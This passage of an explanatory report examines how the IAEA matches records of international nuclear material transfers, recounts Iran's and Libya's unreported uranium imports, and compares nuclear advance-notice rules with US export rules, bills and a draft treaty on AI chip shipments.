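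These are records, and one shipment can produce many of them. Each batch needs at least one record, and a batch that contains both uranium and plutonium needs one for each element. The eight cylinders would produce eight export records if each was a separate batch, while a delivery of 60 fuel assemblies could produce 60. The 20,670 records for 1985 covered the 544 shipments of unirradiated material mentioned earlier and several hundred shipments of irradiated material, so an average shipment probably had around 20 records.

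A match rate of 99 percent therefore does not mean that the IAEA confirmed 99 percent of shipments. The unmatched 1 percent of records could be a few entire shipments or one record from each of many. The match rate also counts a milligram sample the same as a cylinder of enriched uranium.

According to Gilligan and colleagues, states were reporting about 900,000 transactions a year by 2016, of which about 500,000 were domestic or international transfers. The IAEA's software could match about 95 percent of the domestic transfers but only 25 percent of the international ones.

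The rate of machine matching for international transfers seems to have hardly changed in three decades, although computers improved enormously. Nardi's figure for 1985 is 29 percent and the later Oak Ridge figure is 25 percent, but the two may have different bases. Nardi's is a share of the records that the IAEA had matched by either method, while the Oak Ridge figure seems to be a share of all international transfers. Machine matching accounted for 26 percent of all export records for 1985, which is close to the Oak Ridge figure.

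Frazar and colleagues report that, as of 2014, about 3,000 to 4,000 records remained unmatched each quarter. If all of these were new, they would make up around 3 percent of a quarter's total, based on 500,000 transfers a year. Some are probably much older, since Gilligan and colleagues warn against leaving cases open for "months, years, or even decades".

Newer figures cover the number of reports but apparently not the match rate. The IAEA received 877,373 inventory change entries in 2018 and 778,615 in 2019. Germany sent 131,344 of the 2019 entries, while Canada, one of the world's largest uranium exporters, sent 6,568. So the number of entries is a poor measure of how much material a country trades.

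The lack of public match rates is not surprising, given the IAEA's confidentiality rules. Mummah, Jackson and colleagues (2024) had to simulate reports for *Advanced Algorithms for Scrutiny of Mandatory State Reports Declarations to the IAEA* because, they write, outside researchers have no access to real ones.

### A match that fails

Nardi gives an example of two mistakes that together defeat both the program and the staff. Applied to one of the eight cylinders, it could look like this:

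| Entry | State A's export report | State B's import report |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 17 March | 14 April |
| From | Enrichment plant | State A |
| To | State X | Fuel plant |
| Batch name | C3107 | UF6-0412 |
| Material description | OGRB | OGRB |
| Uranium | 1,540,000 g | 1,540,000 g |
| Uranium-235 | 76,230 g | 76,230 g |

State A has entered the wrong country code, and the fuel plant has given the cylinder its own batch name. The program searches state X's reports for batch C3107 and finds nothing. It also can't match state B's import, because state A has reported no such export to state B.

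The IAEA's records now contain an unmatched export and an unmatched import. In its next import communication, the IAEA will ask state X about a cylinder that state X never ordered. State A's semi-annual statement lists both entries, so an official there might notice that the weights are identical. An IAEA analyst could also check the advance notices, which listed state A as the source and state B as the destination.

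Even if the country code had been right, the program would have failed because of the batch names, but a person could have quickly matched the entries by weight and date.

Until someone finds the mistake, the accounts look the same as if state X had received the uranium and hidden it. This is the main harm of careless reporting, because each false alarm takes up staff time and thousands of clerical errors make a real diversion harder to notice.

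### Why so many matches fail

A major reason the program fails is that the exporter and importer use different names for the same batch. The importer often does not know the exporter's name or needs another one for its own operations. A plant may also split an arriving batch into several, or combine several into one.

Wrong codes are another cause. In a second exercise from Oak Ridge, Neptune reports an export to a foreign plant that has already been decommissioned. A national authority should catch such errors before it sends the report, but not all authorities can. According to the IAEA, the authorities in 20 states with at least one safeguarded facility had a limited ability in 2019 to check what operators told them.

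Late reports cause many temporary failures, which disappear when the report arrives. Gilligan and colleagues conclude that inaccurate reporting is the bigger problem.

Shipments are especially hard to confirm from the voluntary reports that nuclear-weapon states make under INFCIRC/207, because one state may report a transfer that its partner leaves out, and the reports need not contain all the details that the program uses. In 1986, Nardi wrote that these five states took part in most international transfers, so gaps in their reports could affect a large share of the records.

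These problems are less serious within a single country, because the national authority can require both plants to use the same batch names and codes. That probably explains most of the difference between 95 and 25 percent.

### Proposals for better matching

In February 2016, Oak Ridge brought together officials from the United States, Canada, Japan, Euratom and the IAEA to discuss transit matching. Most of their recommendations, which Gilligan and colleagues set out, concern office routines:

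- Exporters should send importers the batch names and weights, and importers should use them in their reports. They can submit corrections afterwards.
- Each national authority should have one permanent email address for questions about matching, so that messages still arrive when staff change.
- Authorities should check reports electronically before sending them, train their staff regularly and get to know their counterparts in the main partner countries.
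- Nuclear-weapon states should agree with each other in advance on which transfers they will report.
- The IAEA should explain more precisely why a record failed to match.

Copying the batch name looks like the best of these proposals because it takes very little effort and deals with a major cause of failure. The exporter would have to pass on the name in time, and the importer would have to keep track of two names if its own system needs a different one.

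The officials also suggested agreements under which two countries would notify each other of shipments in advance and confirm their arrival directly. Under such an agreement, state B could tell state A on 14 April that the eight cylinders had reached the fuel plant. State A would not have to wait for a statement from the IAEA, and the two authorities could correct a wrong country code before either reported to the IAEA.

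Another proposal was to publish each country's number of unmatched transfers in the IAEA's annual safeguards report. This would put pressure on governments that ignore the IAEA's questions, but it could be unfair, because an exporter with perfect records would still have unmatched transfers if its customers reported badly.

*Correlating Container IDs with Batch Names* (Whitaker, Gilligan and Oakberg, 2015) examines using container numbers to help with matching. A number on the cylinder travels with the shipment, so both plants can read it. Uranium hexafluoride cylinders already carry a serial number on a metal plate, but plants often add their own markings, which can cause the same confusion as different batch names.

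A more ambitious idea would replace the exchange of reports with a blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries users cannot secretly change. Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues (2019) built a test version with simulated data, described in *Transit Matching Blockchain Prototype*. It checks each record for a match as soon as a state enters it, and scores the match from zero to one instead of labeling it "matched" or "unmatched". The score falls if the weights, the number of items or the dates differ too much. An inspector could then see whether a mismatch came from a missing item or only a late ship.

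The score and the faster matching would be useful, but Frazar and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary software could provide both and that only the tamper-proof record needs a blockchain. Their prototype also had to let every national authority read the others' records, and states would be unlikely to accept that.

The prototype would not have solved the failed match above either, because it calculates a score only if the two records already have the same batch name.

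## What happens when a state does not report an import?

If a state does not report an import, the IAEA can still learn of it from the exporting state's report. If neither state reports the shipment, the IAEA has no reports to compare and needs other evidence. Iran did not report a 1991 import of natural uranium for more than 11 years, and Libya hid a 1985 import from the Soviet Union for almost 19. Both shipments were far below the threshold for advance notice.

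### Iran's uranium from China

The main source on the Iranian case is the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, which Director General Mohamed ElBaradei sent to the Board of Governors in June 2003. Iran had received about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium compounds in 1991. By 2003 it was storing them at a laboratory in Tehran that it had never declared.

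The IAEA had repeatedly asked the supplier state about transfers to Iran, but the supplier confirmed them only shortly before ElBaradei visited Tehran in February 2003. Iran acknowledged the import when the IAEA then asked about it. ElBaradei's report does not name the supplier or explain what first made the IAEA ask. According to the Arms Control Association, an American research group, a US State Department official identified the supplier as China. The environmental group Bellona reported that Iran's nuclear chief, Gholam Reza Aghazadeh, also confirmed the purchase from China.

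The IAEA's November 2003 report on Iran gives more exact weights, which make it possible to reproduce the calculation in effective kilograms.

| Compound | Weight | Share of uranium | Uranium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium hexafluoride | 1,005 kg | 67.6% | 679.6 kg |
| Uranium tetrafluoride | 402 kg | 75.8% | 304.7 kg |
| Uranium dioxide | 401.5 kg | 88.1% | 353.9 kg |
| Total | 1,808.5 kg | | 1,338.2 kg |

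For natural uranium, the weight of uranium is multiplied by 0.0001, which gives 0.134 effective kilograms. The IAEA's figure is 0.13. Iran could have received seven such shipments within three months without having to give advance notice.

China didn't have to give the IAEA advance notice either. It had not yet joined the NPT, and its voluntary promise of 1991 covered only exports above one effective kilogram. The safeguards rules clearly required only one message, Iran's inventory change report.

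### Why Iran still had to report the import

In a letter of 26 February 2003, Iran argued that it did not have to report the uranium because the total was below one effective kilogram. The relevant articles are in Iran's safeguards agreement, *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (IAEA, 1974).

| Article | What it requires | Minimum quantity | Effect on the 1991 import |
|---|---|---|---|
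| 34(c) | Imported material pure enough for fuel or enrichment "shall become subject to the other safeguards procedures specified in this Agreement". | None | All three compounds came under full safeguards. |
| 98.J | The definition of an inventory change lists "Import" as an increase. | None | The import was an inventory change. |
| 63(a) | The state sends reports "showing all changes in the inventory of nuclear material" within 30 days after the end of the month. | None | Iran owed a report by 30 January 1992 at the latest. |
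| 95(a) | The state gives notice of an expected import "if the shipment exceeds one effective kilogram". | One effective kilogram | Iran owed no advance notice. |

Iran owed no advance notice of the import, as it argued, but it was wrong to conclude that it owed no report. The IAEA explained that Article 95 adds a duty for large imports without removing the general duty to account for material. Iran sent the missing report on 15 April 2003, more than 11 years late.

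An official who read only the articles on international transfers might have made this mistake honestly, because Article 95 is the only one that requires Iran to announce imports. But other parts of the agreement make little sense on Iran's reading. Article 65 lets a state combine very small changes, such as analysis samples, into one entry, which would be pointless if the state did not have to report them. Article 37 lets a state ask the IAEA to exempt up to ten tonnes of natural uranium from safeguards, and no state would need that exemption if smaller amounts were already outside the accounts.

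Iran had also asked for exemptions from safeguards itself. In 1978, the IAEA exempted 70 kilograms of depleted uranium compounds at Iran's request, much less than Iran imported in 1991. Iran's nuclear authority therefore had reason to know that small amounts came under safeguards.

### What Iran did with the uranium

Iran's later conduct makes it harder to believe that it failed to report the import by mistake. It turned 376.6 of the 402 kilograms of tetrafluoride into uranium metal in 113 experiments, although none of its existing or planned reactors used metal fuel. It later admitted it had wanted the metal partly for laser enrichment.

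In March 2003, inspectors noticed that one of the small cylinders of hexafluoride was lighter than Iran had declared. Iran said 1.9 kilograms had leaked from two cylinders through faulty valves. In October it admitted using the missing gas to test centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at a workshop in Tehran between 1999 and 2002.

Those 1.9 kilograms equal about 0.00013 effective kilograms, almost 8,000 times less than the threshold for advance notice. The effective kilogram is a reasonable guide to how much inspection a shipment needs, but it can understate how useful the material is for research, because a programme can learn to run a centrifuge with too little gas to matter as raw material for a bomb.

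The November report identified another import that Iran had not reported, 50 kilograms of natural uranium metal. The report dates the import to 1993 in one place and 1994 in another. Iran had used 30 kilograms of the metal in laser enrichment experiments.

The 1991 uranium had never entered the accounts, so the IAEA had to reconstruct its history. According to the IAEA's August 2003 report, the agency had to audit old shipping and processing documents for material that Iran had partly mixed with other uranium. Iran had also dumped some of the waste near Qom, where inspectors could not verify it.

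Samples taken to check the 1991 uranium contained depleted uranium tetrafluoride, which was not in Iran's accounts. Iran then admitted it had made this material in secret experiments, using uranium it had earlier reported as lost during processing.

### Libya's uranium hexafluoride

On 19 December 2003, Libya announced that it was giving up its nuclear weapons programme. Ten days later, it gave the IAEA a four-page list of activities it had concealed, including several imports. The table combines details from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2004) and the IAEA's 2008 report, which closed the investigation.

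| Date of import | Material | Supplier | Reported by Libya at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1980 to 1981 | Ore concentrate containing 1,000 tonnes of uranium | Niger | Yes |
| February 1985 | 56 kg of uranium in four compounds, including 39 kg in hexafluoride | Soviet Union | No |
| September 2000 | Two small cylinders, each with about 25 kg of hexafluoride | Smuggling network | No |
| February 2001 | One 30B cylinder with about 1,600 kg of hexafluoride | Smuggling network | No |
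| 2002 | About 16 kg of uranium compounds for laboratory use | Unidentified, with falsified labels | No |

Libya reported the largest purchase and hid the small ones. Iran had similarly reported 531 tonnes of ore concentrate in 1990, eight years after buying it. A large open purchase gives a country raw material and looks normal for a civilian programme. A few cylinders of hexafluoride are much more useful to a secret enrichment project, because the hexafluoride can be fed directly into centrifuges.

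The 1985 shipment was part of an exchange in which Libya sent the Soviet Union about 100 kilograms of concentrate and received samples of the compounds that a planned conversion plant would have made. Libya probably didn't have to report its export, because the rule on concentrate does not cover shipments to nuclear-weapon states, but it did have to report the samples. The Soviet Union's voluntary promise, like China's, did not cover such small amounts.

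The cylinders Libya received in 2000 and 2001 came through the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who also sold it centrifuges. Based on the contents listed in the table, the three cylinders together held about 0.11 effective kilograms. Libya had originally discussed buying 20 tonnes of hexafluoride, or about 1.35 effective kilograms. That amount would have required advance notice if it had all arrived from one country within three months, though a government building a secret weapons programme would have been unlikely to give notice.

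The IAEA never confirmed where this hexafluoride came from. It analysed the impurities and compared them with its records of other uranium, but found no match. By 2008 it had established only the transport route. A Malaysian police report cited American and British intelligence that the uranium came from Pakistan, while the IAEA had uncorroborated information pointing to North Korea, according to the Arms Control Association.

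Whether the exporting state also broke a safeguards rule depends on which state it was. North Korea had a comprehensive safeguards agreement at the time and would have had to report the export to the IAEA. Pakistan's agreements cover only particular facilities and materials, so it may not have had to report anything.

False labels can also hide an import. Most of the labels on the uranium compounds that Libya bought in 2002 named chemicals that contain no uranium, so a customs officer reading them would have had no reason to suspect nuclear material. The IAEA's August 2004 report says that laboratory analysis found depleted uranium in bottles with such labels.

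### When one or both states stay silent

The table shows what the IAEA can detect when both states report a shipment, when only one does, and when neither does.

| | Importer reports | Importer does not report |
|---|---|---|
| **Exporter reports** | The IAEA matches the two entries. It needs measurements to detect a false quantity that both states have reported. | The export remains unmatched, and the IAEA asks the importer about it. |
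| **Exporter does not report** | The import remains unmatched. The IAEA can inspect the material and ask the exporter about it. | The accounts contain no sign of the shipment. The IAEA needs other evidence. |

An importer will struggle to hide a shipment that the exporter reports. For shipments above one effective kilogram, the IAEA learns from the exporter's advance notice what to expect before the material leaves. For smaller shipments, the unmatched export appears in the accounts some months later. The importer may then blame a wrong country code, which is plausible because such errors are common, but the exporter's documents can settle the question.

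If only the importer reports, the risk is usually lower, because the material is now under safeguards in the importing state. The missing export entry may still matter, because it could indicate a stock that the exporter never declared. More often the reason is innocent, for example that the exporter is a nuclear-weapon state that does not report small exports.

Neither the notices nor the matching can detect a shipment that both states conceal. But such a shipment is hard to conceal if the exporter's material is under safeguards. If the enrichment plant in state A secretly sent one of its 30B cylinders abroad, its books would still include the cylinder's 1,540 kilograms of uranium, so the next physical inventory would be short by that amount. The plant would have to put a dummy in the cylinder's place or invent a loss, as Iran did to hide its experiments.

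A secret supplier therefore needs uranium that the IAEA does not count. China and the Soviet Union had plenty because they were nuclear-weapon states, and the Khan network found some too. If China had reported exports of every size, the IAEA could have asked Iran in the early 1990s why it had not reported the import. Reporting every export would have been an easy improvement, but it would not have helped against smugglers.

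The IAEA learned of Iran's import when the supplier belatedly confirmed it, and learned much of what followed from laboratory samples. Libya admitted its own import, and the IAEA then checked the admission against shipping documents and interviews with members of the network. It found nothing that contradicted Libya's account of the hexafluoride.

An additional protocol improves the chances of finding unreported material because it lets inspectors visit more places and take samples there. Iran had no such protocol in force in 2003, and it at first refused to let inspectors visit the centrifuge workshop or take samples, arguing that only a protocol would require it to allow this.

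### What the IAEA can do about a missing report

Most missing reports are probably clerical mistakes, and the state corrects them when the IAEA asks. If the IAEA suspects something worse, Iran's agreement and others based on the same model provide several further steps:

- **Special inspection (Articles 73 and 77).** If the state's information is inadequate, the IAEA can request access to more places and records. It needs the state's agreement, and the Board or an arbitral tribunal can deal with a refusal.
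- **Urgent demand (Article 18).** The Board can use its power under paragraph 18 of the model agreement to demand immediate action, without waiting for arbitration.
- **Report to the United Nations (Article 19).** If the Board finds that the IAEA cannot verify that there has been no diversion, it may report this to the IAEA's members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. Under the IAEA's Statute it can also cut off assistance, ask for the return of supplied material and equipment, and suspend the state's membership rights.

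The IAEA cannot fine a state or confiscate uranium. Economic sanctions have to come from the Security Council or from individual governments.

The Board increased its pressure on Iran gradually. In June 2003 it expressed concern and urged Iran to correct its failures. On 12 September it used the language of Article 18, deciding that it was "essential and urgent" for Iran to correct them by the end of October. Iran responded in a letter of 21 October, admitting the centrifuge tests and the laser programme.

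The Board nevertheless waited until September 2005 to find Iran in non-compliance, and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. The file that the IAEA (2006) sent to the Council was more than 200 pages long and included an extract from the Board's meeting of June 2003.

Libya's case took less than three months. On 10 March 2004 the Board found Libya in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council "for information purposes only", while praising its cooperation. The Council took note in April and imposed no penalty. The Board probably acted so quickly because Libya had already admitted everything important and no government wanted to punish it for confessing.

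Iran's 1991 import and Libya's three cylinders from the Khan network contained similar amounts of nuclear material, 0.13 and 0.11 effective kilograms, so quantity does not explain why the two countries were treated differently. Cooperation seems to have mattered far more. Both countries had also concealed enrichment work, and the Board probably would not have gone to the Security Council over an unreported import alone.

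### Iran's enriched uranium in 2026

The current dispute is about an export of Iranian enriched uranium that may never happen. Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). That is 159 effective kilograms and more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA has not been able to verify how much of it survived or where it is.

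In June 2026 an American official told Reuters that the United States would receive the uranium under a deal with Iran, according to the Russian news agency RIA Novosti (2026). The interim accord that US officials released a few days later required, at a minimum, that the uranium be diluted inside Iran under IAEA supervision, but not that it be sent to the United States, according to AzerNEWS's *US-Iran interim accord links nuclear curbs to economic revival* (2026). In November the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, Mohsen Rezaei, ruled out sending any of it abroad and said that Iran had told Russia this.

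If Iran changed its mind and remained in the NPT, it would have to notify the IAEA of any shipment of more than about 2.8 kilograms of this uranium. After two rounds of air strikes, Iran would probably be reluctant to put the place and date of packing in writing, even though the IAEA has to keep the notice confidential.

Inspectors could measure and seal what Iran packed, but they could not easily show that Iran had packed everything. The IAEA had the same difficulty with the uranium that left Kazakhstan in 1994, and it is worse in Iran. Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites or seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) adds that the IAEA does not know the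 plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

Diluting the uranium in Iran would involve no international transfer, so Iran would not have to give notice under Article 92. The inspectors would still have to establish how much uranium there was before the work began.

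## Do any rules already require advance notice of AI chip shipments?

One US rule requires exporters to give the government 25 days' notice before sending certain AI chips to China and some other countries without a licence. The notice goes only to the US government, which can refuse the export. The rule does not cover the chips that matter most for large AI models. No international body receives notice of chip shipments, although researchers have drafted a treaty under which one would.

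### Why governments want to know where the chips go

An AI accelerator, such as Nvidia's H100, is a chip, or a module built around one, designed to train and run AI models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 and notes that developing a leading model takes thousands of such chips. Like enriched uranium, accelerators are expensive, specialised and made by few suppliers.

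The United States restricts sales of advanced accelerators to China mainly to keep them from strengthening the Chinese military. The restrictions do little if a buyer in a third country sends the chips on to China. Nash (2026) reports in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that in late 2026 federal investigators were examining whether companies had unlawfully rerouted chips, and that the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian firms.

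Supporters of a treaty to limit AI development have a different reason. A government that promised to stop training powerful models could break its promise in a secret data centre, so other governments would want an account of its chips.

### The 25-day notice to the US government

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, created the licence exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) in a rule published on 25 October 2023. It took effect on 17 November, according to the Cargo Systems Messaging Service's customs bulletin *New BIS License Types C67 (NAC) (Notification required) and C68 (NAC)*. A licence exception lets a company export a controlled product without an individual licence if it meets set conditions, and the main condition for NAC is the notice.

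The rule sorts chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. The rule also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. This second measure makes it harder to avoid the controls by selling several small chips in place of one large one.

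NAC covers two groups of chips. The first is data-centre chips just below the top category, which under the 2023 rule starts at a TPP of 4,800, or lower for very dense chips. The second is powerful chips that their makers don't design or market for data centres, such as the best gaming cards. An H100 is a data-centre chip with a TPP more than three times the 4,800 threshold, so it needs a licence.

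Like the effective kilogram, TPP weights products by how much they matter. But BIS applies it to each chip, while the IAEA's threshold applies to the whole shipment. Chips with a TPP below 1,600 fall outside these performance categories no matter how many the buyer orders. A shipment of 10,000 chips with a TPP of 1,500 each would need no NAC notice, even though its total processing performance would equal that of about 950 H100s.

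NAC covers shipments to Macau and to countries under a US arms embargo, including China. It also covers shipments elsewhere to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in one of these places, so a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia is covered. In practice NAC mostly applies to China, because it does not override the separate embargo rules for countries such as Iran.

BIS's rule, *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, requires the exporter to have a written purchase order before it ships and to complete most of an ordinary licence application. The notice gives the chip's total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, and includes a data sheet showing how the maker designs and markets the chip. It also names the parties to the sale and gives the shipment's volume and value, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Census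 Issues AES Codes for Exports Under BIS License Exception NAC* (2024).

Guidance in BIS's *License exceptions* limits each notice to one final recipient and one end user, and bars distributors from being a party to it. The ban on distributors is sensible, because a company that buys chips for resale often cannot say who will use them.

The application form has fields for the price and the intended use, neither of which appears on the IAEA's forms. But BIS's list of contents for a NAC notice does not include serial numbers or the date and place of packing, so an official who wanted to look at the chips before they left would have to ask the exporter where they were.

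One notice can also cover many shipments. If an exporter expects to sell a customer 10,000 chips over a year, it can notify BIS once, with an estimate of future sales, and ship the first 500 after 25 days. It needs a purchase order for each later delivery but no new notice, as long as the totals stay within its estimate. BIS therefore learns about the business relationship well in advance, but not about each shipment.

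The US government can follow individual shipments through the Automated Export System, its export database. The exporter has to enter its Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) authorisation number there before the goods leave. For air cargo, the usual deadline is two hours before departure, which is enough time to stop a suspicious box at the airport but not to plan an inspection.

If BIS registers a notice on 1 March, it has until 26 March to answer. It can confirm that the exporter may use NAC, or it can require a licence application, which it may then refuse. The exporter needs the authorisation number, so it cannot treat silence as consent. A government shutdown, a natural disaster or a computer failure of several days pauses the 25-day count.

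BIS has said that it reviews these notices for national security and that exporters should not expect routine approval (McClafferty and Mince, 2024, *BIS Clarifies Notification and Licensing Requirements*). NAC is therefore closer to a simplified licence than to the notice in INFCIRC/153, which only requires the exporting state to tell the IAEA about a planned transfer.

In April 2024 BIS moved some other destinations into a separate exception, Advanced Computing Authorized, which requires no notice. The contents list in BIS's *15 CFR Part 740* still included both exceptions in August 2026.

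### Selling data-centre chips to China

More powerful chips need a licence, and until January 2026 BIS normally refused one for China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X are within these limits. BIS now decides such applications case by case if the exporter meets several conditions:

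- The chips sent to China and Macau may have at most half the combined TPP of the same product shipped to customers in the United States. If American customers have received 400,000 H200s, exports can reach 200,000.
- The exporter must show that its sales to China will not delay orders from American customers.
- The buyer must describe its physical security and how it checks its own customers.
- The exporter must list intended remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, because a customer can use a chip over the internet without ever receiving it.
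- An independent American laboratory must test every shipment before export.

The laboratory test is the closest equivalent in the chip rules to an IAEA inspection before packing. The laboratory certifies that the chips are no more powerful than the application states, and the exporter must send BIS the certificate before the chips leave. The laboratory cannot have a financial stake in the sale beyond its fee, and BIS can disqualify it at any time.

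However, the laboratory checks less than an inspector would. It can test a representative sample, and the rule does not require it to count the whole shipment, record serial numbers or seal the boxes. The certificate would still be accurate if someone removed 100 H200s after the test.

The test must take place in the United States, so chips made elsewhere have to go there first. They would presumably incur a 25 percent tariff on entry, according to a legal analysis, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The American rule allows the kind of burden on trade that the drafters of INFCIRC/153 wanted to avoid.

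The rule does not require the buyer or the Chinese government to confirm that the chips have arrived, though BIS could make this a condition of a particular licence. In any case, Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s by early December 2026, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

Operators of foreign data centres can have reporting duties too. In October 2024 BIS created a programme that let operators who passed a security review receive accelerators without a licence for each shipment, in return for periodic reports and on-site reviews. These reports help BIS check what happened to the chips, but they come after delivery. Faisal reports that Nvidia will also require specialised cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track their chips for government audits.

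### Bills before the US Congress

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to equip advanced chips sent abroad with a mechanism for checking whether someone has diverted them. It would apply to exports to any country, including American allies, because smugglers often buy through companies in countries that face few restrictions.

Members of the House of Representatives introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Its text, as quoted by Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, sets out three things that bear on notice:

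- Within a year of the law's enactment, the Commerce Department must require a security mechanism. Periodic audits at the buyer's site would be enough, and so would a chip that signals its location.
- Within the same year, the department must issue a rule on reporting to BIS. Companies would report when the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, or when there is evidence of tampering.
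- The department may, if it chooses, maintain a register showing where each advanced chip sold abroad is and who uses it.

None of this is advance notice, because a chip could leave the country without any new message to the government, and BIS would hear about it only if a later check failed. The optional register would be more useful to compare with nuclear safeguards, because it would resemble the inventory that the IAEA keeps for each state. Rehman argues that the register should be compulsory, partly because a future treaty could build on it. This seems right, since a government that starts recording chips only after signing a treaty would have to find the ones already exported.

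Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits give a dishonest buyer time to move chips before the auditors arrive. The IAEA faces a similar problem with visits announced 24 hours ahead, but it can compare what its inspectors find with the accounts of both states. An auditor under the Chip Security Act might have only the buyer's records and the exporter's invoices.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, called the tracking requirements potentially infeasible in March 2026. Nvidia, one of its members, privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). This account relies on Foster's recollection because Nvidia put nothing in writing.

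A second bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress 30 days to block certain licences for chip exports. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, 2026), which Representative Brian Mast proposed in June 2026, shows how such a period could work. It would require BIS to send Congress each application and proposed licence at least 30 days before approving it, or 60 days in the summer. Congress would learn the quantity, technical specifications, end user and conditions, and could stop the export by passing a joint resolution.

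That notice would cover only the licence. Once BIS had issued it, the amendment would not require anyone to tell Congress when the chips left or whether they arrived. Mast's text would also exempt approved American operators from some licence requirements when they send chips to their own data centres in most countries. These operators would have to undergo an annual audit or attest that they had followed the rules.

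In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three export-control bills, including these two, to the annual defence bill. China denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The administration has been less enthusiastic than Congress about new limits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further restrictions (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026).

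Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the defence bill on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law, but it had not by 5 December.

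### Draft treaties

An early proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), lists monitoring advanced hardware among the aims in its preamble. The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, sets out duties for each government to serve a similar aim.

The proposed agreement would start with the United States and China and would create an international inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body. Within 120 days, each country would have to declare every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. The declaration would list the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. Countries would update it at least every 90 days.

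Under Article V(6), a country must tell the inspectorate about any planned transfer of AI chips at least 14 days ahead, whether or not the chips will cross a border. The inspectorate must approve the transfer, and its inspectors may watch. If the chips are going abroad, both countries must coordinate with the inspectorate on the route, custody and receipt. In an emergency, a country can move the chips first and report the transfer as soon as practicable.

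Suppose state A wants to send 1,000 accelerators to state B on 15 March. State A must give notice by 1 March and wait for approval. State B is involved from the start, but the article sets no deadline for it to confirm that the chips have arrived. If state B last updated its declaration on 14 March, the declaration might not list the new chips until 12 June.

The draft has no separate form for the notice and does not say what the notice must contain. Article V(6) also sets no deadline for the inspectorate's answer, so state A's chips could sit in a warehouse long after 15 March. A presumption in favour of transfers between member countries should make refusals rare. But the United States and China could each veto the inspectorate's decisions, which might let either hold up a shipment between two other countries.

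It is also unclear whether small shipments are exempt. Article V(6) applies to "any planned transfer of AI chips", and the draft's definition of an AI chip includes graphics processors. Read literally, it would require a shop to get approval before posting one graphics card. Scher and colleagues probably did not intend this, since they allow small groups of chips to stay outside monitored sites and decided against registering every sale of a single powerful chip. A threshold like the effective kilogram would solve the problem.

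They leave it to annexes, which nobody has written yet, to define AI chips more precisely and to set out methods for monitoring factories and rules for destroying old chips. They cite the NPT as a precedent for deferring these details.

Some verification researchers are looking for ways to monitor chips through the hardware itself. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Aarne and colleagues that mechanisms able to withstand covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Until then, a treaty would have to rely on declarations, notices and inspections. Records of chip locations would also help later, because technicians would need to find existing chips to retrofit them with these mechanisms.

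### Comparison with INFCIRC/153

The table compares the nuclear rules with the American rules in force, the two American bills and the 2025 draft agreement. The row on notice to Congress follows Mast's amendment.

| Rule or proposal | Who receives notice | Do both ends report? | Can anyone stop the shipment? | Does anyone confirm receipt? | May an inspector come? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INFCIRC/153 | IAEA, normally two weeks before packing | Yes, both states | Not the IAEA | Yes, the receiving state | Yes, at packing and unpacking |
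| NAC (in force) | BIS, 25 days before the first export | No, only the exporter | Yes, BIS | No requirement | No provision |
| January 2026 rule (in force) | BIS, through the licence application and test certificate | No, only the exporter | Yes, BIS | No requirement | A private laboratory tests a sample before export |
| Chip Security Act (not yet law) | Nobody before export; BIS if a later check fails | No | No new power | Indirectly, if a check locates the chip | Possibly, for audits at the buyer's site |
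| Notice to Congress (proposal) | Congress, 30 days before BIS approves a licence | No | Yes, Congress | No requirement | No provision |
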